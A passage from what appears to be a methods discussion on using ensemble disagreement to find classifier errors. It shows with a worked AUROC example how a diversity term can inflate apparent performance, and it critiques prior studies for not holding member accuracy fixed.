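A diversity term can appear to improve error ranking by creating errors that are easy to find. Suppose an ordinary ensemble misclassifies 5 of 100 images, and its disagreement ranks those errors no better than chance, for an AUROC of 0.5. With a diversity term, the ensemble misclassifies the same 5 and another 10, and its members disagree more about those 10 than about any image it gets right. The AUROC for its own errors is now

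(5 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 15 = 0.83

even if the original five errors are as well hidden as before.

A fair test would rank inputs by each of two ensembles' disagreement and compare how well the rankings pick out the same fixed set of errors, such as those of a separate classifier. The ensembles should have the same design and number of members, see the same unlabelled data, and differ only in the diversity term. They should also be equally accurate on the new inputs, since more accurate members can contradict a classifier's mistakes just by being right. The comparison should cover several seeds, and the penalty weight should be set without using the test errors.

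The world-model and car studies had no diversity term, and Eisenstein and colleagues varied only seeds, so their results can't provide this comparison. Chen and colleagues came closest when they varied the number of training rounds in a test on digits. With one round, there are no provisional labels and so no induced disagreement. Further rounds raised the F1 score. The classifier whose errors were to be found stayed the same, which meets the first requirement, but the members' accuracy was not held fixed. Chen and colleagues observed that correct provisional labels make the next ensemble more accurate, so some or all of the gain could have come from better members rather than the added disagreement.
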